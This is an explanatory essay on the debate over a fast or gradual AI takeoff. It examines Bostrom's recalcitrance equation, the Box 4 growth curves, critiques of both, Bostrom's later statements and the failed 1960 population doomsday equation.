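# Bostrom's Superintelligence and the dispute over a sudden or a continuous AI takeoff

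## What is an AI takeoff, and what would make it sudden or continuous?

An AI takeoff is the period in which machines would go from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond that of all humanity combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve itself would probably make this transition quickly, and he illustrated the argument with a growth curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. Critics expect progress to come in many connected steps, held back by physical limits, the need for data, slow experiments and diminishing returns. The two sides disagree partly about how AI research works, but much of the dispute comes from writers using the same words in different ways, especially "slow" and "singularity".

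### Good's argument and the self-improvement loop

Both sides start from an argument much older than Bostrom's book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

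In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing argument for why the improvement should continue after the first round. If people build a machine more intelligent than any human, it will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Because people designed this first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

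The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements can go on forever and still stall. If each gain is half the size of the last, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the argument assumes a minimum gain at every step, which rules out such a series. His reply is logically correct, but the argument then depends on that assumption, and Good's reasoning about who can design what doesn't determine how large the steps are or how quickly they come. Chalmers required only that each step beyond human-level AI come "within decades", though he allowed that "within years" would not be unreasonable. So someone can accept Good's argument in full and still expect a gradual takeoff.

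The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's gains in ability help produce the next gains, in itself or in a successor. The term covers more than a lone program rewriting its own code. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies it to the whole range from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon die out. In this usage, a team of engineers who build the next model with the help of the current one is already in the loop, which describes the leading companies in 2026 fairly well. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, cite an OpenAI measurement from mid-August of 3.1 workdays of AI agents' running time for every human workday in its research organisation. They add that running time measures activity and does not show how much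 faster the research goes.

The strength of the feedback in such a mixed loop depends on how much of the work the improved tool affects. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed, gives the example of Google making web search 10% faster. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the company saves 0.05% of its working time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. If a 10% improvement applied to nearly everything the staff did, their output might rise by close to 10%, and the feedback would be noticeable. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which most of the effort that improves a system comes from the system itself.

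Some writers define self-improvement more strictly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, follow the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in separating weak self-improvement, where a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, where it gets better at improving. Good's intelligence explosion requires the strong form, but a team of humans and AIs whose research methods keep improving would also meet that requirement.

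### What "singularity" means

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) popularized the word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He used it to mean a break in history, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This definition concerns what people can foresee and implies very little about the shape of any graph. Vinge described the change as an "exponential runaway", and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Good had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge quoted him and wrote that he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030.

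In mathematics, a finite-time singularity occurs when a value in an equation grows without limit as a definite date approaches. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines an AI singularity this way, as a measure of capability that becomes infinite in finite time. The best-known example of such an equation concerns world population. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Infinity marks the point where such an equation stops describing the world, and Ord doubts that anyone who models intelligence explosions believes otherwise.

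"Singularity" can also mean an abrupt jump in ability, with no intermediate stages, though "discontinuity" is a better term for this. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) treats discontinuity as one of three features common to all careful accounts of the singularity, along with acceleration and superintelligence, and traces the metaphor to black holes rather than equations. But the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), uses "discontinuity" differently, for a turning point in human history after which people's fate depends largely on artificial agents. This is close to Vinge's meaning, and a smooth rise in ability could bring it about. Chalmers applies "singularity" to Good's loop itself, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

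In a "point-like" singularity, growth increases without limit as a single date approaches. Chalmers recalls being fascinated that "all of human history might converge to a single point", and a little disappointed that later discussions dropped the idea. Point-like growth is extreme, but the arithmetic of growth shows that it isn't a jump.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The table shows three quantities that each start at 1 and initially grow at 0.1 units per year.

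| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | infinite |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so its doubling time stays constant. In the hyperbolic column, the doubling time shrinks. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5, and the third 1.25. Any finite number of these intervals adds up to less than 10 years, and the infinite series adds up to exactly 10.

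All three columns follow one formula, in which ability A grows at the rate k × A^p. Here k is a constant and p, the feedback exponent, measures how strongly present ability drives further growth. With p = 0, ability has no effect on its own growth, so it rises in a straight line. With p = 1, the growth rate is proportional to ability, which gives an exponential. Any p above 1 gives a hyperbola that reaches infinity at some date (the table uses p = 2). Under other formulas, ability can outgrow every exponential without becoming infinite at any date.

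Chalmers describes a mechanism that would produce the hyperbolic pattern, first set out by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. It assumes that computer speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are human-level AI systems running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings is over in four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since designers can become faster without becoming more intelligent.

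Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech the word "exponential" means alarmingly fast. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. An exponential takeoff could therefore last longer than a human lifetime. Thorstad also warns against extending any of these curves too far, because much rapid growth is the lower half of an S-shaped, or logistic, curve that levels off. World population grew exponentially or even faster from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it flattening at around 11 billion by 2100.

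### Speed and continuity

Before year 10, the hyperbolic column passes through 2, 5, 10, 100 and every number between them. The same is true of Bostrom's illustrative curve. In Thorstad's summary, intelligence on that curve doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Someone who checked on the machine once a month would report a huge leap at the end, but checking every minute would show steady, if frightening, progress for nearly the whole climb. Whether a takeoff is fast is therefore a separate question from whether it contains a jump.

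Ord gives an example of a takeoff that is both fast and continuous. Let A(t) be the level of AI ability that human researchers working alone would reach by year t. If AI speeds up the whole process tenfold, the level becomes A(10t), so a decade's progress arrives every year and the curve keeps its basic shape. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human researchers would have needed ten years and twenty successive systems to get from human level to superintelligence. With the speedup, the same twenty systems would appear in the same order within a year, about one every two and a half weeks, and every intermediate level of ability would still exist for a while.

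A takeoff could also be slow and still contain a discontinuity. AI systems might improve gradually for thirty years after matching people, and then a single new algorithm might make them more capable than all of humanity combined.

Software improves in steps because developers build it in versions, so whether a takeoff is sudden or continuous depends on how large a step is compared with the earlier trend. Ord compares the process to the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. When the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps that each last about a tenth of a second, and for most purposes one can treat the rise as smooth. A takeoff is fast if each cycle of the feedback loop is short or adds a lot. It jumps only if one cycle adds far more than the cycles before it, as might happen if a last missing insight turned up when everything else was ready, a possibility Bostrom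 raised. If instead many separate parts of the research process have to improve together, and AI takes over the work gradually, the steps stay small even when they come quickly.

Whether a takeoff is continuous also depends on who is observing it. Ord worries that self-improvement would allow larger jumps in ability between model releases, so that society loses the chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful systems. If a company built all twenty of the systems above but released only the last, the takeoff would be continuous inside its laboratory but sudden for everyone else.

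Bostrom classified takeoffs only by duration. *Superintelligence 6* describes his scheme as measuring the time from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff of several weeks falls between the fast and moderate categories. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, mainly because the effort going into improving the machine would grow as the machine itself contributed, but he did not rule out a slow one.

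Later writers used the same words for different speeds. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares Bostrom's durations with a definition from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and if the world economy went from that rate to doubling annually, it would be changing faster than ever before. Bostrom would call a takeoff of that length moderate. Two people can therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow".

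Christiano's test also differs from Bostrom's in that it measures economic output rather than ability, and the two can grow at different rates. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. Output then surges with no four-year doubling beforehand, so the takeoff is not slow by Christiano's definition, even though the technology never improved suddenly.

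## Why did Bostrom expect the step from human level to superintelligence to be quick?

In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence* (pages 62 to 77 of the 2014 edition), Bostrom asked how long a machine that matched people would need to become radically superintelligent. This question is independent of when machines will reach human level, so someone can think that human-level machines are a century away and still expect the step from there to superintelligence to take a week. Bostrom argued that a takeoff, if it came at all, would "likely be explosive", meaning that it would last anywhere from minutes to years. Much of the book's later argument depends on this, because a quick takeoff would most easily give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

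### The milestones and the equation

Bostrom's human baseline is the intellectual ability of a representative adult with access to the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. His civilization baseline is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. He fixed both at their 2014 levels, so neither rises if people later become more capable. A takeoff starts when a machine reaches the human baseline and ends when it reaches strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the civilization baseline.

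As the system becomes more capable, it may reach the crossover, the point at which it starts doing most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom didn't tie this point to a particular level of ability. In an endnote he allowed that it might be an interval, during which the system overtakes the outside researchers on one development task after another. The book is therefore consistent with a slow handover of research from people to machines.

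He wrote the speed of the climb as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into improving a system, weighted by quality, so a hundred good engineers supply more of it than a hundred poor ones. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If a team's work raises a system's score by 10 points in one year, and the same amount of equally good work raises it by only 5 points in the next, recalcitrance has doubled.

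Bostrom called the equation "merely qualitative" because he had not specified how to measure any of its terms. It is almost a definition of recalcitrance, since anyone who knows the effort and the resulting improvement can calculate the recalcitrance. Any prediction requires further claims about what happens to effort and recalcitrance near human level.

Katja Grace, the researcher who wrote *Superintelligence 6*, set out those claims in ten steps and marked the assumptions that the argument seemed to need but that Bostrom had not stated. A shorter reconstruction has six premises and a conclusion:

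1. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. When a machine reaches the human baseline, its recalcitrance will probably fall, or at least not rise much.
3. People will put more effort into improving the machine once it shows that much promise.
4. Growth will therefore carry the machine to the crossover within minutes to years.
5. After the crossover, each gain in the machine's ability adds proportionally to the effort that improves it.
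6. Recalcitrance will not rise steeply between the crossover and strong superintelligence.
7. So the whole takeoff will probably last minutes to years, and not decades.

Bostrom spent most of the chapter on premises 2, 3 and 5. Grace considered the period before the crossover the most controversial part of the argument, because there it depends on either explosive growth from mostly human effort or a crossover that is already close. She didn't think the argument as a whole succeeded.

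### Why a human-level machine might be easy to improve

Bostrom thought that going beyond human ability might not be harder than reaching it, because the obstacles after human level may be of a different kind. He compared the problem to a jigsaw puzzle, which starts easily with the corners and edges, gets harder in the middle, and becomes easy again when few gaps remain.

The contrast is clearest for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running it as software. Engineers might need hundreds of scanning machines and much better image interpretation to produce the first emulation. To improve it, programmers could change the number of neurons in some region of the cortex and see what happened, or they could scan someone more talented. Recalcitrance, or the difficulty of making further progress, would drop sharply, then rise again as they used up the easy improvements.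 Bostrom expected much slower gains from enhancing people and organizations. Better diet and education now bring diminishing returns, genetic selection has to wait for children to grow up, and the enormous effort put into improving organizations raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

For AI, Bostrom considered algorithms, content (roughly, what the system knows) and hardware separately, and found algorithms the hardest to judge. A brain emulation project would have a visible milestone, such as a working insect brain, from which researchers could estimate the remaining distance. AI research might have no such milestone, and researchers could seem lost until a breakthrough showed that the goal was close. If only one insight was missing, finding it might cause a true discontinuity, in which the system leapt from below human level to far above it "without even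 touching the intermediary rungs".

Bostrom's next example is an AI with two subsystems. One uses specialized problem-solving techniques, the other reasons in a general way, and the AI always adopts the better solution. In the table's invented numbers, the specialized subsystem stays at 50, while the general one starts at 10 and doubles every month.

| Month | Specialized subsystem | General subsystem | Whole system |
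|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 160 |

For more than two months the developers' work seems to achieve nothing, so anyone who watches only the whole system will think its recalcitrance is very high. Then the general subsystem overtakes the specialized one, and the whole system's ability starts doubling every month although nobody is working any harder. The rate of improvement changes suddenly, but overall ability still rises from 50 through 51 and 52 without skipping any level, so the example supports a fast takeoff but not a jump.

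Bostrom took the chapter's best-known image from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued that the "village idiot" and "Einstein" are almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, because they have nearly identical brains. People think of them as the two ends of the scale. An AI could therefore improve steadily for years while people dismissed it as stupid, and then cross the whole human range in about a month. Bostrom concluded that building a machine as smart as the village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving it until it was much smarter than any human.

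Yudkowsky describes a machine that moves along the scale at a steady pace but appears to people to jump. His image also doesn't specify how fast the machine moves. A short distance takes a short time only if AI keeps moving along the scale at least as fast as before, which premises 2 to 6 are supposed to show. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* made a related point about the algorithm examples. The two subsystems and the village idiot show how observers could mistake low recalcitrance for high recalcitrance. Only the missing insight is an example of recalcitrance that is actually very low, and the commenter thought that such last-minute breakthroughs seldom happen on a large scale and are no more likely in AI than in any other project.

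Bostrom's second argument was that a machine could become more capable by learning more, even if its algorithms were hard to improve. He imagined a descendant of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages. The descendant reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. It thinks faster than an adult and remembers more, but it knows much less, so it might be about as good as a person at solving problems. Within a few weeks it has read and mastered the Library of Congress. It now knows far more than anyone alive, and Bostrom would call it at least weakly superintelligent, although its algorithms have not changed. The example works only if the machine has enough memory to keep what it reads and had not already absorbed all that text by the time it reached human level.

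Hardware offered the simplest gains. Once a program works at human level, its owners can run more copies of it or run it on faster machines, and in the short term twice the money buys about twice the computers. Bostrom noted that someone whose program ran on a single PC could scale it up by a factor of thousands for "a mere million dollars". He thought custom chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred. New factories and better chip technology would normally take several years. Bostrom was less sure that extra computing power would also improve the quality of a system's thinking.

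An overhang is a stock of resources that already exists when the first human-level system arrives. In a hardware overhang, the world already has enough computers to run many copies of the system at high speed. In a content overhang, it has libraries and an internet that the system hasn't read. Bostrom considered an overhang of algorithms less likely, though he mentioned neural networks as a possible past case. Researchers had shelved them because they needed too much computing power, then revived them when graphics processors made them practical to run. A system can use up an overhang only once, so an overhang can start a takeoff more easily than it can sustain one.

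### Why the effort would grow

In Bostrom's equation, the rate of progress is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. If recalcitrance doubles while optimization power grows tenfold, progress becomes five times as fast. Bostrom therefore held that a fast takeoff doesn't require low recalcitrance, and could happen even if improvements were becoming somewhat harder to find.

He divided optimization power into the contributions of the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. Before the crossover, most of the effort comes from people. Bostrom expected this human effort to rise as the machine's promise became clear, because researchers would work harder, the project would hire more of them, and investors would pay for more computing power. The rise would be steepest if human-level AI came as a surprise. A small and obscure project could then become the centre of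 a worldwide effort, although some of that effort would go to its competitors.

Grace did a rough test of whether a surge of money speeds up a technology, using renewable energy, which she chose before looking at the data. Public research funding in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and the measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. The comparison was informal and covered one technology, and she offered it only as a first example. Still, it suggests that premise 3 could be true without making the takeoff much faster. Doubling the money may add much less than double the optimization power, or the money may arrive just as the easy improvements run out.

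In the simplest case after the crossover, the system supplies all the effort, so doubling its capability also doubles the effort it applies to its next improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance keeps falling as ability rises, growth follows the curve that becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be "mere seconds" in some scenarios, where the improvements were to software or came from an overhang. Growth would be slower if it had to wait for new chips and factories, though it could still be very fast by the standards of the world economy.

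At this stage, the argument depends heavily on premise 6. If every doubling of the machine's ability also doubled its recalcitrance, the extra effort and the extra difficulty would cancel, and ability would rise at a constant rate. Bostrom's argument therefore needs recalcitrance to grow more slowly than the machine's own contribution, though recalcitrance need not be low. He gave reasons to expect it to drop around human level. He also suggested that it might stay low for some distance beyond the crossover, perhaps until the system approached physical limits, but he did not show that it would.

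The feedback also requires intelligence to be a quantity that can double. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Bostrom uses the word in incompatible ways. If intelligence means the whole range of human cognitive abilities, a machine that surpasses people will be better at designing AI, but its designs may not increase any single quantity. If intelligence means one measurable quantity, like IQ, the equation makes sense, but a machine could have a great deal of it and still be useless at designing AI.

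Bostrom gave a partial answer in an endnote, where he explained that what matters most in the equation is the machine's ability to do the design work that improves it. Read this way, the equation describes skill at AI research, and the feedback no longer depends on a general theory of intelligence. But this also narrows the conclusion to AI research. A machine could become superhuman at that within months, but it would take a further argument to show that its grasp of politics or biology would improve at the same rate.

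### How confident was Bostrom?

Bostrom acknowledged that a fast takeoff sounds fanciful. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. Nothing in human history has changed the world that much within a few years, let alone hours, so the base rate for a fast or moderate takeoff is zero. He wrote that such a change "lacks precedent outside myth and religion". An endnote mentions that global nuclear war is widely recognized as a way the existing world order could end within hours, but that is a precedent for sudden destruction, which is much easier than sudden invention.

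He also conceded that the recalcitrance curve near human level was "not yet well characterized" and that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level machine. His two growth curves were illustrations, and the only claim he attached to them was that strong feedback around the crossover tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. A takeoff that lasted thirty years instead of a hundred would fit that claim, so the claim can't by itself support the conclusion that a takeoff would "likely be explosive".

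Bostrom ends the chapter by granting that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a favourable review in *Futures*, took Bostrom to be saying that the possibility of a fast or moderate takeoff should be "taken quite seriously", and added that the book "hardly settles the issue". Bostrom's arguments do support that weaker conclusion, because he identifies several ways in which a human-level machine could improve quickly, none of them absurd. To conclude that such a takeoff is "likely", one has to estimate how probable each of them is, and the chapter contains almost no numbers for doing so.

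### Which assumptions have not held up?

Several of the chapter's most vivid scenarios begin with a small project that reaches human level cheaply and unexpectedly. Bostrom considered "nine hackers in a basement", though he also discussed secret state programmes and large commercial efforts. The companies that build the leading systems in 2026 employ thousands of people and are among the most closely watched in the world. Bostrom expected money and talent to rush in after a machine reached the human baseline, but the rush began well before any machine had clearly done so. More effort can still arrive, but an industry that already attracts enormous investment can't multiply its funding overnight as an obscure project could.

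Today's AI also no longer fits the picture of a machine that has never read a library. Developers train language models on huge collections of books and web pages, which is largely how the models acquire their general abilities. A system like Bostrom's fast-reading ten-year-old would already have read most of the available text on its way to human level, as a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* predicted in 2014. New kinds of data, such as experimental results or records of AI agents at work, could still help, but somebody has to produce them first.

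Scaling is also no longer cheap. Developers train the largest models in data centres that cost billions of dollars, so nobody can make the next training run a thousand times larger for a million dollars. Bostrom had considered a case like this, though he treated it as the exception. He wrote that the first human-level machine might come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, after Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power per dollar) had expired, and he gave this as a reason why the takeoff might be slow.

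These changes weaken premise 2 more than the rest of the argument, and they don't remove every overhang. A company that has trained a large model can use the same computers to run many copies of it. The new data centres could also run any much more efficient algorithm that someone discovered later, so the missing insight, if there is one, could now be applied to far more hardware than in 2014. Premise 5 never depended on projects being small or on there being libraries that AI had yet to read. If AI systems come to do most of the work of AI research, the feedback that Bostrom described will operate inside a large company just as it would have in a small project.

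### What Bostrom has said since

In 2025 Bostrom told The London Standard "It's all happening now" and said the speed of the past several years had impressed him, as Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* reported. He was describing progress so far, which is compatible with almost any view of how long the takeoff itself will last.

He was more specific in a February 2026 interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*. Asked whether the greater danger lay in a sudden breakthrough or in a slow accumulation of power, he answered, "I think developments will be rapid." But when asked which of his earlier beliefs he now held less confidently, he said that the period in which AI systems are roughly human-level and can hold a conversation had turned out to be "at least several years long".

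This fits poorly with the picture of a machine that crosses the human range in about a month. How much it matters for the takeoff depends on the point from which the takeoff is measured. If the conversational systems of the mid-2020s had already reached the human baseline, a takeoff of minutes or days is no longer possible, and the transition is moderate at the fastest. If they were still below it because they lacked abilities that an ordinary adult has, the takeoff had not begun and could still be fast. Bostrom's phrase "roughly human-level" fits both readings, and he didn't say that he had changed his estimate of the takeoff's length.

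In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also asked when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He modelled its arrival as a single launch, but noted that it may instead be a "more continuous and distributed process" of small advances and deployments. In the model, developers first become able to deploy artificial general intelligence, and may then pause before deploying it fully. Bostrom assumed that safety research would go very quickly for the first weeks or months of the pause, while researchers studied the real system and slowly raised its capabilities, and then fairly quickly for about another year. Under many of his assumptions, the best pause lasted months or a few years. He summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

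Such a pause is possible only if developers can hold a system near human level for months. In the fast takeoff described in the 2014 book, people might not notice anything unusual until it was too late, so they would have no time to decide on a pause. The newer paper doesn't argue that such a takeoff is unlikely, but its main recommendation would be useless if one happened. Competition could also cut the pause short, since Bostrom estimated that the leading company is ahead by "a small number of months".

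In the paper, Bostrom also argued that policy could create an overhang. If governments halted AI development while chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could exploit several years of accumulated progress as soon as the halt ended. He warned that the resulting advances might be explosive, and more dangerous than if AI had developed steadily, partly because society would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

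## Does self-improvement lead to infinite growth at a point in time?

Some equations for self-improvement become infinite at a definite date, and Bostrom's illustrative curve is the best known of them. This happens only if each round of improvement can take less time than the last, with no lower limit. If a round has a minimum length, the infinity disappears, however large the gains are. Growth can still be extremely fast, so ruling out a singularity does little to settle how long a takeoff would last.

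### The two curves in Box 4

In Box 4, near the end of the chapter on takeoff speed, Bostrom worked through two cases of his equation. He wrote I for the system's intelligence and chose units in which a system of intelligence I applies I units of optimization power to its own improvement.

In the first case, recalcitrance is a constant, k, and the system does all the work:

dI/dt = I / k

The solution is an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of about 0.69k. The doubling time stays constant because a more intelligent system applies more effort but also needs a larger gain to double its intelligence, and the two effects cancel exactly.

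The second case produces the famous curve. It begins well before the crossover, when outside researchers supply a constant effort c, the system contributes almost nothing, and its ability doubles every 18 months. Bostrom chose this figure to match Moore's law combined with progress in software. If constant effort keeps doubling a system's ability, each unit of effort must be buying a larger and larger gain, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I:

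dI/dt = c / (1/I) = c × I

Bostrom then assumed that recalcitrance would go on falling in the same way once the system joined in the work. Total effort becomes c + I, and the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover the system contributes as much as everyone else, so I = c. Solving the equation from that point, with t in months, gives

I / (I + c) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

All of Bostrom's numbers follow from this equation. When I has doubled to 2c, the left side is 2/3, so 2^(t/18) is 4/3 and t is 7.5 months. When I has grown a thousandfold, the left side is 1000/1001 and t is 17.97 months. The book gives 17.9, but I has grown only about 260-fold by then. As t approaches 18 months, the right side approaches 1, which requires I to grow without limit.

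The time from the crossover to the singularity equals the time ability took to double before the crossover. If ability had been doubling every ten years, the same equation would reach infinity ten years after the crossover. The 18 months in Bostrom's curve therefore comes from the figure he took from Moore's law, and the equation itself doesn't determine whether a takeoff would last months or decades.

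The next table also runs the equation backwards, to show what happens on both sides of the crossover.

| Ability (crossover = 1) | Months after crossover | Length of the latest doubling, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −23.8 | 15.3 |
| 1/2 | −10.5 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 14.9 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 17.97 | 0.03 |

The curve is continuous, with no kink at the crossover. Doubling times had been getting shorter for years and keep getting shorter afterward. By the book's definitions this is a moderate takeoff, because the climb takes a year and a half from the crossover, and longer if the machine reached human level before that. Growth looks explosive only at the very end. The system completes its thousandfold gain about 19 hours before the singularity and a millionfold gain about a minute before it. Bostrom didn't expect the equation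 to hold that far. He wrote that its assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner".

The assumption may already be wrong at the start. Bostrom pointed out in an endnote that Moore's law had not run on constant effort, since the chip industry kept hiring more people and building more expensive factories. He thought an 18-month doubling for constant effort was more plausible once software progress was included. If effort had been doubling every 18 months along with ability, the historical record would imply constant recalcitrance, and the curve after the crossover would never become infinite.

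### The feedback exponent

In both cases, ability A grows at the rate k × A^p. When a system does all the work of improving itself, its effort is proportional to A. Dividing that effort by recalcitrance that varies as A^s gives a feedback exponent p of 1 − s. If recalcitrance is constant, s = 0, so p = 1 and growth is exponential. On Bostrom's curve, s = −1, so p approaches 2 as the system's own effort grows much larger than that of the outside researchers.

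If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, s = 1 and p = 0, so ability grows linearly with time. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) contrasts this linear growth with Bostrom's explosion. Benthall was mistaken in writing that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance, but neither of the worked cases in Box 4 includes it. With a moderate rise, s = ½ and p = ½, so ability grows as the square of time. That can be quick for a while, but it eventually falls behind every exponential.

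Economists also derive this formula, but from a different starting point. Ord starts from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which two things hold research back. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. They also find the easiest ideas first, so progress slows in proportion to A^β as technology A advances. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, and growth is slower than exponential.

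Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the computers can run, which adds λ to the exponent:

p = 1 + λ − β

The model has a singularity whenever λ is larger than β. With invented values of λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, p is 1.3 and efficiency becomes infinite at some date. Swapping the two values makes p 0.7, and growth stays slower than exponential. Ord points out that this is an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since the researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself smarter.

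Any value of p above 1 produces a singularity in this formula, but the singularity may be far off. If ability initially grows at 10% a year, it becomes infinite after 10/(p − 1) years, which is 10 years when p is 2, 100 years when p is 1.1, and 1,000 years when p is 1.01. In the last case, the first thousandfold gain takes 67 years, compared with 69 for an exponential with the same initial growth rate, a difference too small to detect in measurements of real AI systems.

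### A singularity that failed to arrive

The equation that had world population becoming infinite on 13 November 2026 is a useful test because that date has passed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot predicted this only if population "grows as it has grown". Willms gives the general form of the equation in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted it to 24 historical estimates, and the best fit had a feedback exponent of about 2, as in Bostrom's curve.

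The equation fit well for a surprisingly long time. In 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was ahead of its prediction, according to Willms. The formula stopped fitting in the 1990s, long before the growth it required became biologically impossible. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population, which was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months, less than the length of a pregnancy, by the end of 2025.

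Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't believe his own equation's prediction of an infinite population and was using it to get attention. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen added that the paper's fine print gave the date an error of five and a half years either way.

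So an equation can describe two thousand years of growth, predict the next three decades fairly well, and still be useless for forecasting the singularity it implies. Ord similarly argues that models of intelligence explosions could be worth using if they fit much of the rise in intelligence better than an exponential does and explain why the rise accelerates, even if they fail near its peak.

### Faster than exponential without becoming infinite

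With the formula k × A^p, any growth that outruns every exponential also becomes infinite at some date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Suppose instead that ability grows at a rate f(A), where f can be any function that stays above zero. At that speed, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains between the starting level A₀ and infinity gives the date of the singularity:

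t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral has a finite value, ability becomes infinite at t*. If the integral grows without limit, ability never becomes infinite, although it may exceed any given level.

The condition is easier to see by adding up the time each doubling of A takes. When f is kA, every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time. When f is kA², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total is finite. An intermediate case is kA log A, where the doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Growth is then super-exponential, but there is no singularity because the sum of this series is infinite.

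This kind of growth is also very fast. If a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, with the logarithmic factor scaled to start at 1 as well, it reaches 5.6 after ten years, about 600 after twenty, and nearly 200 million after thirty. From the same starting value and growth rate, an exponential would reach about 20 after thirty years, and a hyperbola with p = 2 would become infinite after ten.

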